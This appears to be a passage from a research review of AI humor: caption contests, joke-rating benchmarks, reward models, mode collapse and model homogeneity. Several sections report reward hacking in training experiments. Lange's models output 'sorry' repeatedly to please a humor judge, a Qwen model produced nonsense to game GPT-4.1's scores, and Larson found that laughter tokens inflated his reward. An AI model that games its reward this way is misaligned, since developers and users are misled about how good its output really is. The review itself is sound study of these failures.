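The editor's figure reflects his judgment of craft as well as humor. He explained that the human captions were "better phrased and more concise even independent from being funny." A reader who doesn't mind a wordy caption might have laughed at more of Claude's.

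### Editors, crowds and professional joke writers

An expert's taste can differ from the crowd's even when no AI is involved. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert caption writer ranked captions perfectly in a test built from the editors' finalists. On pairs ranked by the crowd, the expert agreed with the crowd 60% of the time when the gap between the two captions was wide and 40% when it was narrower. One person's results are weak evidence, but they fit the paper's explanation that experts value originality and craft while crowds prefer jokes that are easy to get.

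Spangher and colleagues therefore treat the editors' choice of three finalists and the crowd's ratings as separate labels, and they have a project rule against using crowd ratings as the truth about what is funny. However, the labels are not fully independent, because the editors see the crowd's ratings before they choose.

Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) argue in *How funny is ChatGPT?* for using ordinary raters, because comedy is usually meant for the general public. They add that research on art suggests experts attend to structure, while other people judge a work by how it makes them feel.

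Toplyn and Amir present the opposing case in *JEST*, a test of whether AI models can rate jokes. They hired seven television joke writers, with more than 120 years of combined professional experience, and asked them to rate 80 short texts from 0 to 3 for how funny a typical American adult would find each one. Such writers have heard hundreds of studio audiences laugh or stay silent, so they should know what the public finds funny better than any single member of the public does.

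The writers' average ratings ranged from 0.35 to 1.74. All seven were predicting the reactions of the same audience, so even if their own tastes differed, at least some of them must have misjudged how much that audience would laugh. Toplyn and Amir based the final ratings on the three writers who used the scale most evenly, who were also more generous than the rest. This mostly made the texts seem funnier overall and barely changed their order, which was nearly the same whether the ratings were averaged over the three writers or all seven.

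Several models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family agreed well with the three writers. The best, GPT-5.1, scored 0.74 on a measure of agreement that penalizes large errors more than small ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had deliberately included plain sentences that were not jokes, and the three writers rated about a quarter of the texts "not funny." A model that gave exactly those texts a 0 and everything else a 2 would score about 0.75, even if it couldn't tell a mild joke from a great one. GPT-5.1 may well be able to make that distinction, but the researchers would have to test it on jokes alone to find out.

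Whose judgment a model should learn depends on who will read the jokes. A magazine that wants to keep its style has reason to follow its editor. A chatbot tells a joke to one user, whose taste may differ from both the editor's and the average voter's. Expert ratings are most useful when experts can predict an audience's taste better than a sample of that audience can, which researchers can check by asking the audience.

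### Training a model on the crowd's taste

A year later, much of the same team returned to the caption contest in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They tried to improve on the 67% accuracy that GPT-4 models had reached when comparing a top-ten caption with one ranked around 1,000.

They first gave the model better information. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's cartoon descriptions contained errors, and correcting them raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of the jokes by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy to 76%, while explanations by GPT-4o lowered it to 71%.

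A humor expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. GPT-4o therefore usually had a sound explanation of why each caption was supposed to be funny, but it still often failed to pick the one the crowd preferred. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) also distinguishes understanding a joke from knowing whether a particular audience will like it, and criticizes earlier caption tests for measuring both at once.

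Next, the researchers told models to answer as a typical member of the contest's audience, using nine different personas. The one that helped GPT-4o most, a white female lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York reading the magazine, raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%. That is six more correct answers out of 200, which could easily be luck, especially for the best of nine attempts. Telling GPT-4o that it was Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference. Results for the other models were inconsistent. One persona raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by six points, while every persona made OpenAI's o3-mini less accurate.

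Training on the crowd's choices worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests and tested it on 100 others. They also tested five well-known experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, on 50 pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30s against 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with explanations, examples and its best persona | 67.3% | 53.9% |
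| GPT-4o trained on the crowd's choices | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Experts' average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

On this larger test, GPT-4o without training did no better than the earlier models despite the extra help, so part of the gain from descriptions and explanations may also have been luck. The 15-point gain from training is too large to be explained by luck.

Mankoff, a co-author of both caption studies, did best among the experts, but with so few pairs, his lead over the trained model could be due to chance. The experts often disagreed. Two of them picked the same caption 77% of the time on the easier pairs and 68% on the harder ones, where chance would give 50%.

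Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same crowd's preferences. They showed that a few thousand comparisons are enough to learn much of what this crowd agrees on. They didn't test whether the model could predict what anyone else would find funny.

### From one audience to another

A contest for AI-written jokes led to such a test. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) invited teams to build systems that write short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, or funny captions for animated images. To stop the systems from repeating old jokes, the organizers required each joke to include an unusual pair of words or refer to a recent headline. Thirty-seven teams took part in the contest, which was called MWAHAHA, for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate."

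In the MWAHAHA Competition, people compared jokes from two systems at a time and voted for the funnier one. According to the competition's *Results*, the voters were volunteers from the open web and paid raters from Prolific. The organizers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one rating per system, and gave the same rank to systems they could not distinguish statistically.

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. It used a group of language models to generate 50 candidate jokes for each prompt, then chose the best with a predictor of people's preferences. To build the predictor, the team listed 17 features of jokes, such as dark humor, exaggeration and wordplay. A language model judged which of two jokes had more of each feature, and the team fitted weights for the features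 to match people's choices.

They trained the predictor separately on three kinds of preference data:

- **Reddit:** votes on jokes that people had posted to the forum.
- **Scale AI:** paid raters' judgments of jokes by people and AI models.
- **Humor Arena:** votes on AI-written one-liners from a website the team had built. The team collected 2,543 comparisons there and left out those in which voters called both jokes good or both bad.

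The table shows how often each version of the predictor picked the joke that people preferred.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The predictor trained on Reddit votes did very well when tested on Reddit, but hardly better than guessing for the other two audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that humor depends on the audience. In the terms of the earlier theory, the audience is hidden context, so a score that predicts what Reddit voters reward can be almost useless for predicting what visitors to another website will find funny.

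In the other direction, though, the predictor trained on Scale AI's raters was right 72% of the time on Reddit, so some of what makes a joke popular must carry over from one audience to another. The team found that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation helped to predict preferences in all three datasets.

A likely explanation is that votes on Reddit jokes, like those on Reddit stories, also reflect cues such as the time of posting. If such cues are strongly linked to certain topics or styles, a predictor trained on the votes will learn to rely on them and will make errors where the link is absent. A predictor trained on paid raters never learns those cues but can still benefit from the qualities everyone likes.

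The jokes also differed. Reddit's came from people, Humor Arena's came from AI models, and Scale AI's came from both. A predictor may therefore have failed because the jokes were of an unfamiliar kind, not because the audience had different tastes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show all three audiences the same jokes under the same conditions.

The team also tried asking a language model which joke was better, without giving it the list of features. It did worse than guessing, picking the joke that people preferred only 41% of the time on Reddit, 32% with Scale AI's raters and 37% on Humor Arena. If the model always chose one of the two jokes, reversing its answers for Scale AI would give 68%, better than the trained predictor's 64%. Either the model tended to pick the joke that raters liked less, or the team counted unclear answers as mistakes.

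The contest did not show that choosing among 50 jokes helped. Tikhonov and Ivanov had no votes from the contest's audience to learn from, so they used votes from Humor Arena instead. Castro and colleagues report that a baseline that simply prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a joke tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems scored at most slightly higher than the baseline, and the differences were within the margin of error.

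Predicting whether an audience will be divided seems harder than predicting whether a text is a joke. *SemEval 2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier contest in the same series, collected ratings from 20 people for each of 10,000 texts. Teams had to identify the humorous texts and predict which ones would get widely varying ratings. Their systems did well at the first task but struggled with the second, which developers would need in order to find jokes that some users love and others dislike.

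### Relatable jokes and novel ones

AI judges may also go wrong because they look for different qualities than people do. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. The researchers took 200 prompts from two Oogiri websites and collected eight answers to each. Four Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4 on overall funniness and five other qualities, including novelty and empathy (how relatable the answer was). Three AI models then rated the same answers.

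| Answer | People's funniness rating | GPT-4.1's funniness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human answer with average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1's answer | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
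| Winning answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |

People placed the three AI models' answers between the least popular human answers and the average ones. GPT-4.1 rated all three models' answers above the winning human answers. It also hardly distinguished between popular and unpopular human answers.

Across all the answers, the AI models' funniness ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.17 to 0.27). Noise could explain some of this, because each answer had just four human raters, but it cannot explain the last row of the table, which covers answers written for a different prompt. People saw at once that these answers made no sense, whereas GPT-4.1 rated them almost as highly as real answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them an average of 3.29, even higher than GPT-4.1 did.

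Sakabe and colleagues explain the difference by the quality most closely associated with funniness, which was empathy for people and novelty for the AI models. An answer to the wrong prompt is unexpected, so a model that weights novelty most heavily might rate it as funny.

These are correlations, and people may call a joke relatable because they liked it. Being relatable is also not enough to make an answer funny. People found GPT-4.1's serious answers about as relatable as Gemini's jokes (2.02 and 2.05) but only about half as funny. The finding comes from one comedy format in one country, and readers of *New Yorker* captions may care about other things.

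Leaderboards that use AI judges have the same weakness. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had AI judges compare jokes by nine models, some written for prompts from the MWAHAHA contest. *HumorGen* (2026) reports a similar ranking, in which a Llama model judged 5,250 pairs of jokes and GPT-5 won 605 of its 699 comparisons. Thousands of comparisons make such a ranking precise, but they don't correct the error if the judge consistently prefers jokes that people don't find funny.

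### When AI jokes win

Some studies find that people prefer AI jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz asked 105 Americans with no special background in comedy to write funny answers to nine prompts, such as naming a little-known room in the White House. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 3.5, a far weaker model than any in the Oogiri study. Another 200 people rated a random selection of the answers without knowing their source.

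ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the human jokes averaged 2.20. The gap was modest, but 69.5% of the raters scored ChatGPT's jokes higher on average, while only 26.5% scored the human jokes higher. Age, sex and political views didn't predict which raters preferred ChatGPT's jokes.

In a second study, 217 students rated headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and imitations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing 50 real examples. The real headlines averaged 2.49 and the imitations 2.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gorenz and Schwarz conclude that ChatGPT was no less funny than the professionals. That is too strong, because more students preferred the real headlines (48.8%) than the imitations (36.9%), and the results are compatible with either equal quality or a small advantage for the professionals.

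Yet *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on AI and humor, concludes that the best models still fall short of human abilities. The table shows why researchers can reach opposite verdicts.

| AI model | Human jokes in the comparison | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | By ordinary people | 200 online workers | AI ahead, 2.63 to 2.20 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Headlines from *The Onion* | 217 students | No significant difference |
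| Claude 3 Opus | Ten best of about 6,000 captions | Six online workers | AI preferred 35.4% of the time |
| Claude 3 Opus | Ten best of about 6,000 captions | Former cartoon editor | AI preferred 1.6% of the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most popular Oogiri answers | Four Japanese speakers per answer | AI behind, 1.80 to 2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Least popular Oogiri answers | Four Japanese speakers per answer | AI ahead, 1.80 to 1.23 |

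The oldest model in the table has some of the best results because it had the weakest competition. Zhang and colleagues' caption data isolate the effect of competition, since only the human captions changed while the AI's captions and the judge stayed the same. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Claude 3 Opus beat the ten best human captions 54% of the time, captions ranked around 200 71% of the time, and middle-ranked captions 88% of the time. Whatever that judge's biases, a researcher could have reported either a near tie or a large win for the AI by choosing different human captions.

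Comparing an AI's jokes with contest winners also favors people, because only their best jokes are included. The human captions were the best of thousands, chosen using hundreds of thousands of ratings, while the AI's went straight to the judges. This fairly tests whether a model could win the contest, but not whether it is funnier than a typical person. Comparing the AI with paid survey-takers favors the AI instead, because few of them would pursue comedy as a career.

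Prejudice against AI seemed to matter less in one experiment. In *A funny companion* (2025), people found jokes funnier than texts that were not jokes, and telling them that an AI had written the jokes did not significantly change the size of that difference.

Rating jokes one at a time can also overstate how funny a model is if it keeps telling the same ones. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite an earlier test in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. A rater might find one of these funny the first time, but a regular user would soon have heard them all.

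## Training experiments with humor, prose and images

A reward model that usually picks the funnier of two captions can still be a poor guide for training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their *New Yorker* caption data. They tried to make one small language model funnier with supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate human-written captions), RLHF, DPO and best-of-N. They measured how often a group of the model's captions won overall and how often the group's best caption won.

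### Fine-tuning on cartoon captions

Best-of-N raised the overall win rate but not the win rate of the best caption. Suppose 70% of a model's drafts are dull, 25% are decent and 5% are excellent. Ten drafts then have a 40% chance of including an excellent one. If the reward model filtered out only the dull drafts, a sixth of the rest would be excellent, and ten of them would have an 84% chance of including an excellent one. Since the best caption didn't improve, the reward model probably filtered out excellent captions too, perhaps because they are unusual. If the captions it kept were 95% decent and 5% excellent, they would be much better overall, but ten of them would still have only a 40% chance of including an excellent one.

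RLHF raised the reward model's scores but had a lower overall win rate than best-of-N. Best-of-N is easier because it only requires choosing among finished captions, while RLHF has to train the model to write a good caption for an unfamiliar cartoon in a single attempt. Best-of-N also stays close to the original model. For the best of ten drafts, the KL divergence is at most ln 10 − 9/10, or about 1.4, however wrong the scores are. With RLHF, the distance depends on the penalty the developers choose, and a model that moves further is more likely to produce captions that the reward model overrates. Larson (2026) notes in *Comedic Fool's Gold* that DPO did improve the best caption's win rate over the untrained model.

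RLHF and DPO also made the captions more diverse, although preference training usually makes outputs more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar exception for supervised fine-tuning, which can leave outputs less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. A small model that starts with formulaic captions can easily become more varied. But diversity scores can also rise when captions make less sense, so they are of little use without the win rates.

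### A humor judge as the reward

In a master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) used the same contest to test what happens when the reward model is weak. Lange trained a reward model, the "humor judge," on pairs of captions. On unseen cartoons, it agreed with people's preferences 65% of the time. Lange then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on highly rated human captions and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

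Lange trained some versions on the humor judge's score, some on a second score called CoVO, and one on both. CoVO combines originality, meaning how improbable a caption is according to a language model, with value, meaning how easily the model could reconstruct the cartoon's description from the caption. Lange chose it to represent the theory that a joke sets up a mismatch with expectations and then resolves it.

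None of this made the captions funnier. The humor judge scored every version at an average of 0.847 or 0.848, the same as the fine-tuned model they started from. The versions had hardly changed, and any two of them produced identical captions about 70% of the time.

Lange also asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons. One came from the top tenth of the contest's entries, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the version trained on both scores. The table shows how often people preferred the first caption in each comparison.

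| Cartoons | Human over fine-tuned model | Human over reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned model over reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.9% | 78.9% | 51.8% |
| Higher agreement between raters | 83.1% | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| Lower agreement between raters | 59.6% | 64.0% | 46.0% |

The human lead is smaller in the last row partly because Lange divided the cartoons by how much raters agreed, and win rates have to be closer to 50% when raters agree less. Lange suggests that some raters also lacked the knowledge needed to understand a caption. To get one joke about a rocket car, readers had to know that people test very fast vehicles on Utah's salt flats.

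The humor judge had learned to rely on surface features. Some captions in the data still included their author's name or tag after an @ sign. When Lange removed the tags, 70.5% of these captions scored higher. The judge also gave low scores to captions with dialect spellings or deliberate typos. For a cartoon of hunters camping on a mammoth's back, people preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists," which casts the hunters as skin parasites. The judge scored a generic skin-treatment joke, "I prefer it to the spray," much higher.

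Lange's judge gave only middling scores to many captions that people had rated exceptionally funny, which fits the explanation of why best-of-N may fail to find the best caption.

The problem became obvious when Lange raised the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, by a factor of 100. The judge's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the model wrote the same meaningless text for all 44 cartoons used to check its progress. Versions that collapsed this way repeated "sorry," wrote strings of "myth myth myth" or produced blank space, and the judge scored such outputs above normal captions.

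To check whether the training procedure was the problem, Lange replaced the humor score with a reward for captions above a minimum length. That reward rose by 26% in 500 steps, so the procedure could improve a score that was easy to learn. Lange also removed the KL penalty, let the model see the cartoon and tried other training algorithms, but none of these changes made the captions funnier.

Lange also added nonsense captions, labeled with the lowest possible score, to the judge's training data. The judge learned to recognize most of these captions, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and repetitions of "sorry" still scored above real captions.

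In a smaller experiment, the model changed one word in a news headline to make it funny. In a headline about Puerto Rican migration shaping Florida politics, someone had replaced "Florida" with "tree." People rated the result 0.4 out of 3, but the judge predicted 2.94. Lange concludes that the judge recognized incongruity but not whether anything resolved it. The trained models also learned that jokes about Donald Trump's hair scored well, and replaced "attack" with "toupee" in a headline about terrorism.

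The experiments show that a reward model can rank most pairs of human captions correctly and still be useless as a training target. Disagreement about humor had little to do with the collapse, because hardly anyone would call a string of "sorry" a good caption. Lange also concludes that preference labels on captions cannot capture the knowledge and reasoning that humor requires. Results from small models don't support so broad a conclusion, especially since Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on similar labels and it matched human experts.

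### Training for an AI audience

Developers can have another AI model judge jokes instead of paying human raters. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly.

The first reward was GPT-4.1's rating of how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When the author had GPT-4.1 reward originality as well, the scores rose steadily, but the jokes became strings of absurdities, often ending with a "bonus joke" that GPT-4.1 rated highly and the author did not like. In a third version, the author had GPT-4.1 rate only funniness but consider originality when doing so, and Qwen produced several jokes about people being scammed by the devil. The author's taste is weak evidence, but the experiment shows how a reward for originality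 can lead to nonsense instead of repetition.

Larson tried to prevent such shortcuts in a more realistic setting. Two models talked while working on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. One sometimes teased, complained or pointed out something odd, and the other learned to reply with good humor without being told to be funny. The reward combined a humor score with terms for staying on topic and avoiding repetition.

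For the humor score, a third model acted as the audience. It continued the conversation, and the score depended on the probability that its next message would begin with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, each reply earned

(L + 18.4) / 18.4

or zero if that was negative. The score is therefore 1 when laughter is certain and 0 when its probability is one in 100 million or less. A session's humor score was the average over all the replies.

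Larson found that adding "Haha!" to a reply raised L by an average of 6.36, equivalent to multiplying the probability of laughter by about 580. A laughing emoji multiplied it by about 310. The audience model was predicting how the conversation would continue, and people often answer laughter with laughter.

Larson's first fix was to remove laughter from the trained model's replies before the audience model read them. But a reply still scored about 0.10 higher when it followed laughter from the other speaker, so the trained model could earn credit for that laughter whatever it had written. Removing laughter from both speakers' messages closed this loophole.

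The filter could remove only the expressions on its list. After the fix, "lol," "hahaha" and several similar additions no longer affected the score, but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still multiplied the probability of laughter by 80 to 270. The filter still missed these four during the final training run, but the model did not exploit this. It used each of them in fewer than one in 1,000 replies.

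Larson also tried to measure surprise. A model predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, and a program measured how close the real reply was in meaning to each. To pass, the real reply had to differ from the ordinary prediction and be closer to the one with a twist. Of 50 witty replies, 12 passed, compared with 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled.

A second model could easily detect the shuffled replies because they were not fluent English. But a later version of the test that included this check also rejected some witty replies and failed other checks, so Larson left it out of the training.

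The final training run used the laughter score with both speakers' laughter removed. Larson compared the trained model with the original in 1,000 matched conversations, using a score that multiplied together measures of staying on topic, avoiding repetition, humor and clean formatting. The combined score rose from 0.652 to 0.742, and the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110.

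The humor score rose by 0.009, short of the target of 0.015 that Larson had set in advance. By the formula above, this corresponds to an increase of about 18% in the probability of laughter. That alone would raise the combined score by less than 0.5%, but it rose by 14%, so nearly all of the improvement came from avoiding other faults. Two repeats of the evaluation gave humor gains of 0.015 (just under the target) and 0.009.

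No human raters judged whether the trained model was funnier. Even a larger gain would have shown only that the audience model was more likely to produce laughter. Laughter remained very improbable in most cases, and in an earlier run its average probability was less than one in a million.

Larson had also considered using a scorer trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. It tended to rank office conversations in the opposite order from the audience model. A score learned from cartoon captions may therefore not measure a general sense of humor, though the disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

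### Why models repeat themselves

Mode collapse happens when a model narrows to a few similar outputs even though many good ones exist. In 2023, for example, Jentzsch and Kersting counted 25 jokes that ChatGPT kept repeating. Even if those 25 were equally common, a user who asked for seven jokes would have had a slightly better than even chance of hearing one twice. If some were more common than others, repeats would come sooner.

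Reward models encourage repetition because they score each joke in isolation. The same joke told a hundred times earns its full score every time, unless developers add a penalty for boredom.

Raters may add to the problem by favoring familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes evidence from the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to choose answers to which a language model assigned a higher probability before preference training, even when the answers are equally correct. This preference is called typicality bias. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce the bias, and collecting more of the same data would not remove it.

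Training can turn a mild bias into a severe one. Suppose raters find several jokes equally funny but prefer familiar ones, so that each joke's score is α times the natural logarithm of its original probability, *p*. If the KL penalty has strength β, RLHF ideally multiplies *p* by e^(score/β). The new probability is then proportional to

p^(1 + α/β)

For example, a model might originally tell one familiar joke 40% of the time and three others 20% of the time each. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3, and the familiar joke's share rises to 73%. If developers weaken the penalty to β = 0.04, the power rises to 6 and the share to 96%.

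In this example, everyone has the same taste and the reward model makes no mistakes. The raters aren't necessarily wrong either, because they may enjoy a familiar joke more when they see it once beside an unfamiliar one. The failure comes from treating a preference in a single comparison as a reason to tell people the same joke every time. Better labels would not solve this unless they measured how people feel about repetition.

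Verbalized sampling, the remedy the 2025 paper is named after, changes the prompt instead of the model. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents this as a way to avoid mode collapse without training.

Much of the method's benefit may come from asking for several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has just written, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o had a coverage score of 90% with one version of the ordinary request and 84% when the request also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the scores were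 89% and 90%. Because the questions were simple, the results do not show which method gives better jokes.

Other researchers change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps rare but high-quality answers when building preference pairs, one that gives more weight to unusual answers, and one that rewards novelty and surprise directly. The third needs the most care, because a model can score well on surprise while becoming more repetitive. Lange's originality score favored improbable words in the headline task, but model versions trained on it used fewer different words overall, because the same few words were improbable in many headlines.

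### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another model might not bring much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

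Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings meant to produce varied answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

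Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Answers to unrelated requests typically have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

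Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8. Models therefore repeat ideas two or three times as much as this comparison would predict, a much smaller excess than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

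They also had a language model identify what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weavers appeared in only 3.3% of those original answers, so the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two main groups. The answers did concentrate on rivers, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

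Nobody knows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from AI models. If people did choose the river as often as models do, training on preferences would not necessarily be the cause, though a user who wanted a fresh metaphor would still have a problem.

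A test of whether models are interchangeable has the same weakness, because no one has run it on 25 different human writers. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. If each model had a completely distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would come from about 22 models. The observed average lies between these extremes.

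The two teams also differ on remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p, a word-selection method meant to increase variety, left most answers similar, and they argue that better training is needed alongside such methods. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p showed no clear benefit for diversity in human evaluations run by its own developers, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

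The researchers tested five more elaborate requests, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers with a recognizable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest requests. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. More answers also contained no idea that the labeling model could classify. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

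### Pictures and the limits of a shared score

Developers can also train image generators on scores that predict how attractive people will find a picture. Here a weak reward model and disagreement between people cause separate losses, and a simple calculation can distinguish them.

Suppose a system generates 100 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner will on average score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in one person's rating, measured in standard deviations of that person's ratings, is

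2.51 × a × ρ

where *a* is the correlation between the reward model's score and the true average rating, and ρ is the correlation between the true average and that person's ratings. (This assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the person's private taste.) A better reward model can raise *a*, but only more agreement between people would raise ρ.

The table uses the limits from the study by Leder and colleagues. ρ is 0.71 for faces and 0.43 for abstract paintings, and a perfect personal score reaches 0.89 for faces and 0.86 for abstract paintings.

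| How the system picks one picture out of 100 | Gain for faces | Gain for abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak universal score (*a* = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Perfect universal score (*a* = 1) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Perfect personal score | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Making the weak score perfect doubles the gain in both cases. For faces, the gain is then about 80% of what a personal score could achieve. For abstract paintings it is only half, and no reward model that gives each picture one score can achieve the rest.

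Training a generator on the universal score would also reduce the variety of its pictures. For example, if the true average rating is slightly higher for warm colors and soft light, the generator can raise its score by giving every picture that look. This would serve people with other tastes worst, but even people who liked the look might tire of it. A rising aesthetic score would not reveal either problem, so developers would need to track individual ratings and the variety of the pictures, and ask people to judge many pictures in a row.

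The calculation describes selection under ideal conditions and leaves out how a generator might exploit errors in the score. As Lange's captions show, training hard against a weak reward model can make the true gain negative, even on questions where everyone agrees.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared people's average judgments with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's judgments much less closely for answers that people rated about equally good and for those on which they disagreed. This seems to show that disagreement makes reward models less accurate, but the evidence may be less direct than it first appears.

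Part of this drop would occur with any score. Random error affects the correlation more when answers are nearly equal in quality. When people disagree widely, the average of 25 ratings is also a less precise measure of what the public thinks. To separate these effects from a fault in the reward models, researchers could split the 25 raters into two groups and see how well one group's average predicts the other's on the same answers. If the groups' averages predicted each other well but the reward models predicted neither, the fault would be in the reward models.

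## Experiments on how exposure changes what people like

In the simulations, a recommender either settled on one style or alternated between two, depending on whether repetition made a user like a style more or less. Psychologists have tested the effect of repetition on people since the 1960s and have found that it can increase or decrease liking.

### Mere exposure and satiation

Some of the simulations included the mere-exposure effect. The psychologist Robert Zajonc, who proposed it, argued that repeated exposure alone can make people like something more. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1965), a report that became a famous journal article in 1968, he noted that common words tend to have more pleasant meanings than rare ones. This is weak evidence for the effect, because people may talk more about pleasant things. But Zajonc also varied how often people saw nonsense words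 and unfamiliar symbols, and they gave more favorable meanings to the ones they had seen more often.

People may come to like things they encounter repeatedly because they are wary of unfamiliar things and relax when nothing bad happens. Another explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for liking.

Repetition also causes boredom. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a theory by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that combines the two effects. Growing familiarity raises liking, while tedium lowers it. As an invented example, suppose that familiarity can add up to 2 points to a person's liking for a picture, that each encounter closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and that each encounter also costs 0.05 points in boredom. If liking starts at 5, then after *n* encounters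 it is

5 + 2(1 − 0.8^n) − 0.05n

Liking rises to 6.1 after five encounters and peaks at 6.3 after ten. It is back to 5 after 40 encounters and down to 2 after 100. In experiments with pictures and other visual items, liking tends to rise and then fall, although the numbers vary widely.

The direction and size of the effect also depend on the circumstances. Cutting (2003) notes in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* that the effect is stronger when people see other items between showings and when they give their ratings after a delay. How long people look seems to matter little, at least between 2 and 50 seconds per showing.

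The effect of repetition can also depend on whether people responded favorably at first, as in a 1972 experiment that Cutting cites. *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, a 2019 conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, reported that repetition made people like negative images less. *The Psychologist* covered an experiment with faces in which repetition had no effect.

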